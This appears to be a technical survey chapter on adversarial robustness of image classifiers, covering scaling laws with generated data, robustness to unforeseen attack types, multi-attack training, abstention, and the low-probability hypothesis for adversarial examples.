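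Under their theory, as in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), generated images should work if the classifier that assigns the labels is accurate, the generator rarely produces images that fool that classifier, and the generator can produce realistic images of every relevant kind. These conditions are sufficient in an idealised setting, but no real generator fully meets them.

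In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured how the benefit depends on the number of generated images. They used a newer diffusion model and kept the computation per epoch fixed, so generated images replaced some of the originals in each batch. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. "Best" is the version that did best on validation images, and "final" is the version at the end of training.

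| Generated images | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappeared at about 500,000 images, which is strong evidence that a shortage of data contributes to it. The gains above a million were small partly because the network did not train long enough to use the extra images. With 20 million images, training six times as long raised final accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. A larger network with 50 million images reached 70.69%.

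Wang and colleagues also varied the quality of the images by changing the number of noise-removal steps. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of features in generated and real images, with a lower FID meaning a closer match. Training on a million poor images, with an FID of 35.5, gave 57.78% robust accuracy. With ten steps, FID fell to 2.5 and robust accuracy rose to 62.81%. With 20 steps, FID was 1.8 and robust accuracy was 63.35%. Poor images probably help less because the network uses part of its limited capacity to become robust around inputs that do not resemble the test images.

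FID does not measure everything that matters. Wang and colleagues computed it by comparing the generated images with the training images, so a generator that copied the training set would get a perfect score but add no new data.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also doubt that image quality is the main reason generated data help. They point to earlier work that found diffusion images easier to classify than real ones. Their method trains the classifier to make its features resemble those inside the diffusion model. This raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% and clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% without any generated images, so a classifier can learn from a diffusion model without training on its images.

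### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss on test images, which combines clean and attacked performance:

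L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + FID)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + FID)^0.16

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term is a floor that scaling does not remove, and it rises as image quality gets worse. A separate linear fit gives robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack as approximately 1.258 − 0.750L, where L is the loss.

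Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 300 million different generated images, some of which it saw twice, mixed with the original CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. For a network and dataset of that size and an FID of 1.7, the formula gives:

| Source of the loss | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Limited network size | 0.059 |
| Limited number of images | 0.084 |
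| Floor | 0.563 |
| Total | 0.706 |

This corresponds to an accuracy of about 73%, close to the measured result. Doubling the number of images would lower the loss by only 0.012 and add about 0.9 points of accuracy. With unlimited images of the same quality and a network of unlimited size, accuracy would level off near 84%. If the images also had an FID of zero, the minimum loss would fall to 0.48 and accuracy would level off near 90%.

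The formula also helps a developer decide how to split a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record network was too large for its training data. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher.

They estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at around 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their best network used a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many. By the fitted formula, the most efficient way to use 10³⁰ operations would be to train a network with a few trillion parameters on tens of trillions of images.

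The ceiling is much less certain than the predictions for networks similar to those in the study. It is correct only if both the formula and the straight line hold well beyond the losses anyone has measured. An alternative formula, fitted to the same experiments plus a few more runs, had a floor of 0.52, which would put the ceiling near 87%. An FID of zero is also a doubtful substitute for unlimited real data, for the reason given above. The estimates apply to one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could change all the constants.

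Outside adversarial training, larger datasets appear to improve robustness less than proportionally larger models do. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Most of the models were trained in the ordinary way. The attacks had no norm limit and included geometric masks and changes of artistic style. Attack success rates were 3.2 points lower with a tenfold increase in data and 13.4 points lower with a tenfold increase in model size. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so these simple comparisons do not cleanly separate the two effects.

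### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Robust accuracy may never reach 100%, even with more data, because some attacks change what a person would see in the image. Bartoldson and colleagues found such changes in some of the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. One image of a horse, for example, looked like something else to the human participants after the attack.

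Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can process images, labelled the attacked versions. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest did not clearly show any class.

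The invalid images are not adversarial examples as defined at the start, because their true label has changed or disappeared. The budget of 8/255 was supposed to prevent this, and it mostly does for attacks on weak networks, where changes that look like faint noise are enough. Such noise doesn't change a robust network's prediction, so a successful attack has to alter features that people also use to recognize the image. When the team excluded the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

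The estimate of human performance is rough. The three people correctly classified an average of 64% of the attacked images. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling from the scaling law, but the agreement may be partly luck. The participants belonged to the research team, and the attacks targeted the network, so an attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. People would also have mislabelled nearly 300 of these images without the attack, since accuracy on the clean versions was about 25 points higher, or roughly 89%.

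Training attacks can produce invalid images too, as Bartoldson and colleagues showed with an example that looked partly like a horse and partly like a dog. Adversarial training then teaches the network a label that no longer fits the image, which supports the view of Dong and colleagues that some labels are unsuitable under attack. More data would not solve this problem, because the attack would create it in the new images as well.

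### The current record and its cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of RobustBench, lists 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The network, MeanSparse, has the same architecture as the best one from Bartoldson and colleagues and reaches 93.6% on clean images. The survey's newest entries for this benchmark date from 2024, so the record has apparently stood for about two years. Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% in February 2026, with a higher clean accuracy of 95.13%. The random oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues has a higher reported figure, but RobustBench's rules exclude it.

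The loss in clean accuracy depends on which ordinary classifier is used for comparison. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scores 99.5%, so the record holder makes about 13 times as many errors on unattacked images. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture and training data, so Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture.

| Benchmark | Average gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to a matched model |
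|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

About half of the matches use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. The averages also include many older networks. The current CIFAR-10 record holder's clean accuracy is only about two points below that of ordinary networks of a similar design, which score 95–96%. Extra data explain much of why this gap is smaller, since the generated images raised clean and robust accuracy together. The comparison is also too favourable to the record holder, because the ordinary networks trained without those images.

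## Attack types not used in training

Developers trained and tested the record-holding networks on the same kind of change, which alters each pixel value by at most eight levels. A real attacker may make a larger change, concentrate it on a few pixels, rotate the image, shift its colours, blur it or cover part of it with a patch. Robust accuracy usually falls a long way when testers use a threat model that was left out of training.

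Adversarial training can fail against an attack that uses the same norm as in training but a larger budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained an MNIST network with PGD at a budget of 0.3. Its error was 1.7% under attack at that budget and 100% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, doubling the attack budget from 0.03 to 0.06 raised the error from 59.9% to 90.3%. Adversarial training penalizes wrong answers only within the training budget, so adversarial examples can lie just outside it.

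### The geometry of different norms

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 confines the perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image to a box in 3,072 dimensions. The corners of the box are at the ℓ2 distance of 1.74 found earlier (8/255 × √3072), about 3.5 times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and even a random perturbation in the box has an ℓ2 length of about 1.0. But the box does not contain every perturbation that the ℓ2 budget allows. An ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the box allows. A perturbation of length 0.5 fits inside the box only if it is spread over at least 255 values.

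For a linear classifier, for example, an ℓ∞ attacker lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, while an ℓ2 attacker lowers it by ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the best ℓ1 attack changes the input values with the largest weights. The table compares two classifiers whose weight vectors have the same Euclidean length, √3072 (about 55.4).

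| Fall in score | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 on all 3,072 values | 96.4 | 27.7 | 12.0 |
| Weight of 55.4 on a single value | 1.7 | 27.7 | 55.4 |

(The last figure would be higher if a pixel value could change by more than 1.) Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours the classifier that uses a single value, but that classifier is no safer against ℓ2 attacks and much weaker against ℓ1 attacks.

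Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained an MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, which allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2 reduced its accuracy to 11.3%. The network's first layer had learned to filter out pixel values below a threshold. An ℓ∞ attacker could not raise a black pixel above this threshold, but an ℓ2 budget of 2 is enough to turn 16 black pixels mid-grey. Gradient-free attacks found many adversarial examples that PGD missed because the gradient is zero below the threshold.

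### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, measured how far robustness carries over between five types of attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Three of the attacks limited pixel changes under different norms, one changed the frequency values that a JPEG file stores, and one bent the image (elastic deformation). Training against strong elastic attacks made networks more robust to those attacks but less robust to the other four types. The team also found that testing at a single perturbation budget can mislead, because a network may appear to withstand a new type of attack when the budget is too small for the attack to do much.

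Kang and colleagues turned this approach into a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They kept six attacks for testing: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor, which overlays striped noise. For each attack, they added up a network's accuracy at six budgets and divided by the total achieved by networks trained on that attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as if its developer had known the attack in advance.

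| ℓ∞ training budget, in pixel levels | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average score on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training clearly helps against attacks it did not include. But when the training budget rose from 4 to 16 levels, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points while the held-out average fell by nearly 5. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen the network with the lower held-out average. Training on ℓ2 attacks did better, with a held-out average of 50.7 and gains against every held-out attack except fog.

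In a later revision of the same 2019 paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark to eight core attacks and reported plain accuracy. Each attack applies PGD to the settings of a visual effect, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes. A ResNet-50's average accuracy was 1.6% with ordinary training, 10.0% with ℓ∞ training at 8/255, and 13.9% with ℓ2 training.

Two of the stronger networks show that averages can hide large differences. One is a ConvNeXt-base trained on ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The other is a ConvNeXt-V2-large, a bigger network trained on more images but without adversarial training.

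| Attack | Effect | Trained on ℓ∞ | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | Small changes to all pixels | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| JPEG | Changes to stored frequencies | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| Wood | Overlay of concentric rings | 47.9% | 34.4% |
| Snow | Overlay of snowflakes | 30.2% | 4.0% |
| Elastic | Bending | 23.8% | 39.1% |
| Gabor | Overlay of striped noise | 12.8% | 23.1% |
| Glitch | Colours shifted within horizontal bars | 12.9% | 21.4% |
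| Pixel | Blocks averaged to one colour | 9.7% | 15.5% |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlay of coloured polygons | 2.5% | 16.1% |
| Average of the last eight | | 22.3% | 19.2% |

Robustness to ℓ∞ changes carried over best to the JPEG, wood and snow attacks. On the other five attacks, the ordinary network did better, although its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack was zero. Its size and extra data probably explain part of its advantage.

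Combining adversarial training with data augmentation also helped. On CIFAR-10, PixMix, which blends other pictures into the training images, averaged only 15.0% by itself. Adding it to ℓ∞ training at 4/255 raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy by two points.

### Training on several attacks at once

If robustness carries over poorly to other attacks, a network can be trained on more of them. Tramèr and Boneh did this in two ways, training either on every attack for each image or only on the attack that produced the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8, a network trained on ℓ∞ alone had 16.4% accuracy when the attacker could use either norm. Training on the worse of the two attacks raised this to 61.1%. That is at least five points below the accuracy of networks trained and tested on a single attack, which was 71.0% for ℓ∞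 and 66.2% for ℓ1.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some tasks no classifier can withstand both types of attack. Their example has two classes, with label y = +1 or −1. The coordinate x₀ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates each have mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is proportional to 1/√d.

Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A classifier can rely on x₀ or on the sum of the other coordinates, which averages 300 for class +1 with a standard deviation of 100. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse x₀ but lower the sum by only 2. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, cannot reverse x₀ but can lower the sum by 600.

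Combining the two sources of information does not help. The ℓ∞ attacker can take an input of class +1 and subtract 2η from each of the d coordinates, and the ℓ1 attacker can take an input of class −1 and reverse x₀. In both cases x₀ is then +1 with probability p, and the other coordinates have mean −η. The two attacked inputs have the same distribution but different true labels, so any label a classifier gives is wrong for one of them. Its average error over the two attacks is at least 1/2, no better than giving every input the same label. A similar theorem covers ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts, which can hide the informative pixel among the others.

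Real images are much more complicated than this example, so the theorem does not show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. Some of the loss on CIFAR-10 seems to come from the training method. Rotating an image leaves black corners, so a network could in principle detect them and switch between two specialised strategies. That would give an average accuracy of about 77% over ℓ∞ and rotation attacks, whereas the best jointly trained network reached 73.0%.

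Joint training can also mask gradients. When Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, it again learned thresholds that kept PGD from exposing its weakness. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%. An attacker may also combine attack types by using part of the perturbation budget for each. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both ℓ∞ and rotation attacks was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one type and 56.0% accurate when the attacker could mix them.

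Recent work has mainly reduced the computation needed for joint training. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes a small CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ attacks and fine-tunes it on 21 attacks. Each step uses one attack, and the method favours attacks for which training has recently reduced the loss most across all types.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Before | After |
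|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.9% | 85.3% |
| Average over ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks | 31.1% | 52.9% |
| Average over 18 other attacks | 35.9% | 50.7% |

Computing all 21 attacks at every step took about 20 times as long and gave nearly the same accuracy. However, fine-tuning used all 21 attacks, so the gains do not show how well the network would resist a new one. As a measure of transfer, the 35.9% also depends on the attack budgets, most of which the team set so that the original network would score between 20% and 60%. On CIFAR-100, the same method reached a weighted average of only 28.0% over the 21 attacks.

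Evidence is mixed on whether training on more varied attacks helps against a new one. Kang and colleagues found that training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the held-out average only from 50.7 to 50.9. The two attacks may have been too similar for the combination to help much. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trained detectors of faked images on two attacks and tested them on a third. It concluded that more varied training attacks improved robustness to unseen ones, but that the benefit depended heavily on how well the training and test data matched.

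### Perceptual distance as the budget

Another approach is to replace the norm with a measure of how different two images look. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a measure called LPIPS. It passes both images through a neural network, normalises the values in each layer, and takes the Euclidean distance between the results:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

φ(x) contains the normalised values from all the layers. A slight rotation can greatly change many pixels but leave φ nearly the same, so one LPIPS budget can cover changes that would otherwise need several different norms. In a study with online participants, LPIPS agreed well with their judgements of how visible seven types of perturbation were.

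A network trained against attacks limited by LPIPS, a perceptual distance, had 32.5% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes when the attacker could choose among ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, bending and recolouring attacks. It had not trained directly on any of the five. On the same test, a network trained on ℓ2 attacks had 12.3% accuracy and one trained on ℓ∞ attacks had 0.5%.

The advantage was much smaller on attacks less like those five. On a 100-class version of their benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues measured 26.2% for perceptual training and 22.6% for the best network trained on a norm. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's features raised the figure to 29.5%. A perceptual budget also excludes visible changes that leave the true label intact, such as a bright sticker on a stop sign. Because a neural network computes the distance, its errors about what looks similar become errors in the budget.

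### Low confidence and the option to abstain

A classifier can also decline to answer. Stutz and colleagues argued that ordinary adversarial training generalises badly because it demands high confidence throughout the budget, and high confidence cannot sensibly extend to every possible input. Low confidence can. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, therefore lowers the target confidence as the perturbation δ grows. With K classes, the target is

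λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ)/K for every class, with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))¹⁰

With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 100% for a clean image, 41% at a tenth of the budget and almost exactly 10% at half the budget. The network has had no training on images perturbed beyond the budget, but the hope is that it will stay uncertain there. The system rejects any input for which its confidence is below a threshold, set so that 99% of correctly classified clean images pass.

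The researchers attacked the system by searching for high-confidence wrong answers. The table gives the error after rejection for networks trained only on ℓ∞ attacks at 0.03. The ordinary adversarially trained networks could also reject inputs.

| Attack | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, calibrated | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 48.3% | 39.1% | 59.9% | 68.4% |
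| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 87.1% | 53.1% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 99.5% | 29.0% | 98.3% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1, 24 | 99.8% | 31.7% | 98.0% | 58.8% |
| Any change to 10 pixels | 89.4% | 3.5% | 72.3% | 23.0% |

Calibration helped greatly against attacks in other norms, but not against larger ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10. The calibrated networks also rejected all adversarial inputs built from random noise, while the ordinary networks accepted more than 70% of them.

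These error rates do not count rejections as failures, but an attacker who only wants to stop the system from recognising a stop sign may succeed by making it abstain. The true error may also be higher than the table shows, because the calibrated networks are hard to attack thoroughly and a better search could well find more errors. On SVHN, the best single run of an attack produced an error of 23.6% on the calibrated network, while 84 runs of seven attacks together produced 39.1%. For a comparable network with ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%, so the result depended much less on repeated searches.

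### Adapting to new attacks

Developers can also accept that new attacks will sometimes succeed and focus on recovering quickly. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) work toward a goal called continual adaptive robustness in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. The model's loss must stay below a set limit when a new attack appears. By the end of a grace period, it must be below a stricter limit on every attack known so far.

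Fine-tuning on the new attack is quick but can undo earlier robustness. To reduce this forgetting, Dai and colleagues bound the difference between a model's losses under two attacks:

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average of (D₁ + D₂) + a sampling term

D₁ and D₂ are the farthest each attack can move the model's logits for a given image, and M limits how fast the loss changes with the logits. Unlike Dai's earlier bound, this bound does not require the new threat model to contain the old one. It suggests adding a penalty on how far known attacks can move the logits, during initial training and later fine-tuning. But it gives no guarantee against an unknown attack, because nobody can measure D₁ for an attack that does not yet exist.

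In experiments that introduced attacks one after another, the penalty raised accuracy under the worst of ℓ2, bending and recolouring attacks by 5.48 points. Penalising the effect of random noise instead took less compute and helped in the first round, but preserved less robustness during fine-tuning.

Forgetting can be severe without such precautions. Wang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained network on one attack after another, for three epochs each. Summed over all pairs of attacks, the changes in robust accuracy were a net loss. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most visual effects, but training on most visual effects reduced robustness to norm-bounded attacks. The team attributes the losses mainly to weights drifting too far from values that had worked for earlier attacks.

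### How far robustness carries over

Adversarial training generalises most reliably to other attack methods that search within the same perturbation limit, if the training attack was strong and training did not mask the network's gradients. It also generalises to new images, but less well. Protection against attacks outside that limit depends on whether they exploit features the network learned to ignore. This explains why an ℓ∞-trained network can withstand many JPEG attacks yet fail against coloured polygons, and why training with a larger limit can make the network worse at everything else.

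Whether an attack succeeds depends on the image as well as the attack type. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network, trained jointly on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, had an average accuracy of 64.1% over the two attacks and 61.1% when an image counted as correct only if it withstood both. The figures are close because most images that withstood one attack also withstood the other. In theory, robustness to one of these norms can conflict completely with robustness to the other. For these images it carried over, but only after the network had trained on both.

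## What the low-probability hypothesis says

The low-probability hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why a small change can fool an undefended network on almost any image, which the limits of adversarial training do not explain. According to the hypothesis, models fail on adversarial examples because these examples lie where the data distribution has little probability. The idea grew out of two short remarks in the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, and the remarks used "probability" in different senses.

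### The two remarks

The first remark describes adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling at random around a given image. Probability here means the chance that adding random noise to that image produces an error.

The second remark tries to explain why images that look the same as ordinary ones can confuse a network that classifies new images well. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the set of adversarial examples might be "of extremely low probability", so that a test set almost never contains one, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test image. This time, "probability" means the chance of meeting such an input among natural images. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not have a deep understanding of how often adversarial examples appear.

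### A classifier that fails only on rational numbers

A set of numbers is dense if every interval, however short, contains a member of it. The rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) are dense, yet they take up no length. One can list them in a sequence and cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on. The lengths of these intervals add up to ε, which can be as small as one likes. A number drawn from any continuous distribution is therefore irrational with probability 1.

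Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, used this to build a classifier that behaves as the second remark describes. Its task is to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It gives the right answer for every irrational number and the wrong answer for every rational one. On a random test set it is always right. But it classifies 1/√2 = 0.70710678… correctly and 0.7071 wrongly, although the two differ by less than 0.00001. Every other test number also has a rational number at least as close to it.

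They objected that the analogy doesn't explain why training would lead a network to such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had only pointed to the high non-linearity of deep networks. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, records a similar exchange. One participant observed that a classifier could get a dense subset wrong without affecting its average error. The presenter agreed, but added that it would be hard to prove that a countable dense subset of adversarial examples exists.

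A neural network's errors cannot be dense in the strict sense that the rational numbers are, with some in every interval, however small. The network's logits are continuous functions of the image, so if the right class has the highest logit at x by some margin, it also has the highest logit for all images close enough to x. There is therefore a region around x, which may be tiny, that contains no errors.

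Goodfellow and colleagues also found no sign of fine pockets. On an MNIST image, the network's wrong answers persisted over a wide range of FGSM step sizes. They argued that if errors occurred only at isolated, precise points, it would be surprising for the same examples to fool separately trained networks. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) reports that Gu and Rigazio had likewise found the pockets to be relatively large and continuous.

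"Dense" can therefore mean at most that nearly every natural image has an error within a small distance, which is the observation that needs explaining.

### Five claims in one phrase

Later writers have used "low probability" for at least five different claims:

- **Small probability.** Natural inputs almost never fall in the set of adversarial examples.
- **Low density.** At an adversarial example, the data distribution has less probability per unit of volume than it has at natural inputs.
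- **Little volume.** Adversarial examples fill a small share of the input space.
- **Off the manifold.** Natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of pixel values, the data manifold, and adversarial examples lie away from it.
- **Missed by noise.** Random changes of a similar size rarely produce an error.

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes how the idea led researchers to treat low density as a sign that an input is adversarial. Serban and colleagues list the low-probability and off-manifold claims as separate hypotheses.

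Simple examples show that the claims are independent. Suppose natural inputs have 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and each coordinate is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The squared length of an input is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1, so the length is close to √3072, or about 55.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Suppose also that the attacks below leave the true label unchanged.

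One classifier errs on every input x whose length ‖x‖ is below 50. The density of this distribution is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), so it is highest at the centre, where it is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high as at a typical input. Yet fewer than one draw in 10¹⁴ has a length below 50, because a region's probability depends on its volume as well as its density, and the region near the centre has almost no volume. An attacker can still reach this region from a typical input by shrinking every coordinate by 10%, and the resulting adversarial examples have a higher density than the natural inputs they came from.

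A second classifier errs whenever the first coordinate exceeds 5, which happens for about three natural inputs in ten million. The attacker raises that coordinate by about 5. This lowers the log density by 12.5 on average, but the log density of natural inputs has a standard deviation of 39, so the attacked input has an ordinary density. The inputs the classifier gets wrong also fill half of the input space.

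A third classifier has natural inputs whose last coordinate is always exactly zero, so they lie on a flat manifold. The classifier errs whenever that coordinate is not zero. Every adversarial example is therefore off the manifold, and almost any random change to a natural input produces one. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, noticed that this reverses the 2013 analogy. Because the manifold has no volume, the natural inputs correspond to the rational numbers, while the adversarial examples correspond to the irrational ones.

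| Claim | Errs on rational numbers | Errs below length 50 | Errs when first coordinate exceeds 5 | Errs off a surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small probability | True | True | True | True |
| Low density | False | False | False | True |
| Little volume | True | True | False | False |
| Off the manifold | False | False | False | True |
| Missed by noise | True | True | True | False |

In all four cases, nearly every natural input has an error close by.

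### Density as a guide to what is natural

The example of the centre is well known in research on detecting unusual inputs. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) describes a mismatch in high dimensions between the region of highest density and the inputs people would expect to count as normal. *SCOPED* (2025) gives it as a reason density-based tests can fail. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes testing instead whether an input's log-density is close to the average for natural inputs. Inputs that pass form the typical set. In the Gaussian example, this set is the thin shell at a distance of about 55.4 from the centre. The centre itself fails the test because its density is too high.

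The typical set is harder to define for real images. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that the idea is difficult to extend beyond simple distributions, such as those with independent coordinates, and that nobody had yet used it successfully to judge single inputs from general distributions.

Density also depends on how the image is encoded. Suppose a grey value x is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If the file stores x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2x), which is 5 for a dark pixel with x = 0.1 and 0.56 for a light one with x = 0.9. Every set of pictures has the same probability as before, but the dark pixel now has nine times the density of the light one. Anyone who claims that adversarial examples have low density therefore needs to specify the encoding and compare them with natural images under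 the same encoding.

Disagreements about volume can come from a similar ambiguity. Serban and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had not settled whether adversarial examples occupy small or large spaces. Both can be true. In 3,072 dimensions, if a flat boundary is at distance a from an image, the errors beyond it fill half of the whole space but less than one part in 10¹⁹⁰ of the ball of radius 2a around that image.

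### What high accuracy already implies

The small-probability claim is true of any accurate classifier. Test error is the probability that a natural input falls in the error set, the set of all inputs the model gets wrong. Adversarial examples belong to the error set, so their total probability cannot exceed the test error. If a network is 95% accurate on natural images, adversarial examples have a total probability of at most 5%, even if there is one near every image.

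The low probability of errors therefore cannot explain why they lie so close to natural inputs. For numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the classifier that errs on the rational numbers is almost always right, and so is one that errs only between 0 and 0.0000001. But only the classifier that errs on the rational numbers has errors arbitrarily close to every input.

In high dimensions, though, a small error set with a probability above zero can be close to most inputs for purely geometric reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes how the points within a short distance of such a set can cover most of a high-dimensional sphere. The rational numbers, by contrast, have a probability of exactly zero and are close to every real number only because of how they are arranged. If geometry is the explanation, the errors must have a probability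 above zero but need no unusual arrangement. Whether natural images are spread out in a way that produces this effect is an empirical question.

### The distance to a flat boundary

The geometry is easiest to calculate for noise around a single image. Suppose a model classifies an image x₀ correctly and has a flat decision boundary at distance a. Everything beyond the boundary, a half-space, is an error. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n pixel values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part has standard deviation σ whatever the number of dimensions. The error rate μ in noise is therefore

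μ = Φ(−a/σ), so a = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% puts the boundary at a distance of 2.33σ. The noise itself has a length of about σ√n, which is 55.4σ for a CIFAR-10 image. The nearest error is thus about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Length of noise divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
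| 10% | 1.28σ | 43 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 18 |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 12 |

Making errors in noise 10,000 times rarer, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance to the nearest error.

Lyu and colleagues made an early version of this calculation in 2015. If the noise has the same length as the smallest successful attack, the attack is √n standard deviations away along its own direction, so noise almost never reproduces it. They concluded that noise can miss adversarial examples even if those examples don't lie in a region of unusually low probability. They also suggested that fears about adversarial examples were overcautious, because small natural noise so rarely produces one. That reasoning holds for accidental errors but not for an attacker, who computes the direction.

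Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the half-space formula on real networks. For each test image from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For most images, the noise level and distance came close to fitting the formula, which assumes a flat boundary. Adversarial training increased both. The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

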